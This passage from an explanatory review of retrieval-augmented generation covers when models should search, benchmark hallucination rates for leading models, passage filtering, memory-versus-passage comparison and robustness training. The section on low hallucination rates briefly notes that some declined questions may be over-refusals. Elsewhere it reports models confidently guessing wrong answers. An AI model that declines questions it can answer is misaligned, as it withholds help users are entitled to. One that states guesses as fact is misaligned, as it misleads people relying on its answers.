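*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) also uses uncertainty to trigger retrieval, without training the model, and *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) adapts the idea to models that reason at length before answering. More importantly, many systems now have no separate gate, because the model has a search tool and decides when to use it. Some commercial models almost never search for widely known facts, while the agent that Tang and colleagues trained to avoid needless searches still searched on nearly half of the questions it could answer without searching.

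### How often leading models guess

A model that decides when to search has to detect gaps in its knowledge. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives some idea of how well current models do this. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 open-answer questions, and models answer each one once, without tools. The firm keeps the test set private. The first version, which Artificial Analysis (2025) described as penalizing guessing, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including business and the humanities. For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, and added new ones.

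The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers:

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25 per cent.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are for the models' maximum effort setting.

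More knowledge evidently doesn't make a model guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of the models tested. The same was true a year earlier on the first version of the test, when Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found in *AA-Omniscience* that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly but had guessing rates of 64 and 81 per cent. They suggest that models which know less but seldom guess may suit systems with external tools, since they can leave the questions they can't answer to the tools.

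To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose a system retrieves only when the model declines to answer, and retrieval then produces a right answer 80 per cent of the time (an invented figure). The table ignores partly right answers.

| Per 100 questions | Right from memory | Wrong from memory | Declined | Right after retrieving for declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 88 |
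| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79 |

The number of right answers for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its published net score of 48 (right answers minus wrong ones). It has the most right answers of the three before retrieval but the lowest score after it, because retrieval is never used to correct its 17 wrong answers. Argon is 10 points behind Carbon before retrieval and catches up after it, but needs more searches to do so.

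The comparison penalizes models that guess, though a guess may be the best response when no tool is available. The same model might search if it had a search tool. If the provider supplies token probabilities, someone running the system could use them to catch answers that the model gave despite being unsure. The questions are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't show how often these models guess in ordinary use.

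A low rate is also ambiguous, because the benchmark doesn't record whether a model could have answered the questions it declined. A model that declined every question would score a perfect zero. Some of Argon's 50 refusals may be over-refusals, and each of those would cause an unnecessary retrieval. Carbon's higher accuracy may partly come from attempting questions that Argon would have declined.

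### Filtering what comes back

A gate determines whether to retrieve before any passages are available. A system that retrieves first and then checks the results has to search for every question, but it has better evidence because it can examine the passages. In Mallen and colleagues' test of davinci-003, the retrieved paragraph contained the reference answer in 88 per cent of the cases where retrieval corrected a wrong answer, but in only 14 per cent of the cases where it spoiled a right one.

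Imagine a filter that discards every paragraph without the reference answer, after which the model answers from memory. The model was right both with and without the paragraph on 24 per cent of the questions. It would keep 88 per cent of the corrections and avoid 86 per cent of the losses, so

accuracy = 24 + 0.88 × 17 + 0.86 × 10 ≈ 47.6 per cent

Always retrieving gave 41 per cent and never retrieving gave 34 per cent. No real system could use this filter, because it relies on knowing the correct answer, but it achieves about two-thirds of the gain over always retrieving that would come from choosing perfectly between memory and the paragraph.

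A real filter has to judge whether a passage supports an answer without knowing which answer is right. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, using a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies another. If the passages did not imply the answer the language model had drawn from them, the system used the answer the model gave without passages. This prevented most of the harm from irrelevant text but also discarded passages that would have helped. A passage may support an answer only in combination with another passage or with something the language model knows, and then it does not imply the answer by itself.

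Filters also do little against a convincing false passage, because such a passage still implies an answer, even though the answer is wrong. They may also need to remove nearly every distracting passage, because the first one added to a prompt seems to cause most of the harm.

### Comparing memory with the passages

A system can compare retrieved passages with the model's memory instead of discarding them. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) first has the model write passages about the question from memory. The model then compares these with the retrieved passages, all labelled by source. It groups those that agree, separates those that conflict, and chooses the answer that seems most reliable. Tok-RAG similarly chooses between memory and retrieved passages, but one token at a time.

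Mallen and colleagues found that having a model write down what it remembers before answering gave davinci-003 sizeable gains on PopQA without any retrieval, but did little or nothing for smaller models. It is also slow, taking the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX 70 seconds per question on their machines.

The method should help most when the search has failed and the model remembers the answer. When the retrieved passages are good, the text written from memory can only confirm them or compete with them. If the model's memory is wrong, the method adds a fluent passage supporting the wrong answer. GPT-4 kept its original answer much more often when two passages supported it and one opposed it than when there was one of each. A passage the model wrote itself could have the same effect, even though it only repeats what the model already remembered.

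This matters most for facts that have changed. A model whose training ended before an election will write a confident passage about the previous office-holder. If the system compares that passage with the retrieved one without considering their dates, it may choose the outdated one. Measuring the model's confidence after retrieval may not reveal the error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that standard methods can fail to register greater uncertainty when the retrieved evidence contradicts the answer.

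### Training on good and bad passages together

Another option is to train the model to cope with whatever the retriever returns. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions paired with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages, always with the correct answer as the target. The model cannot succeed by always copying from the passage, because some passages are better ignored. About 1,000 examples were enough to make the model resistant to irrelevant passages while keeping its performance high with relevant ones.

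Later results suggest that training needs the right mixture of passages. When Amiraz and colleagues trained their smaller Llama model on highly distracting passages, it did worse on Natural Questions with ordinary passages than it did after ordinary training. When Zhou and colleagues left the answer out of every training passage, their model in effect learned to ignore passages, and it made poor use of gold ones.

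Training a model to ignore irrelevant passages also affects when a gate should allow retrieval. If the model ignores them reliably, unnecessary retrieval takes time and money but rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the system can retrieve whenever the need is unclear. However, the training described here gives the model no practice at rejecting a relevant passage that is false. Developers also need access to the model's weights or to a provider's training service, and they have to repeat the training when they change models. They can put a gate or a filter in front of any model, including one they can only reach over the internet.
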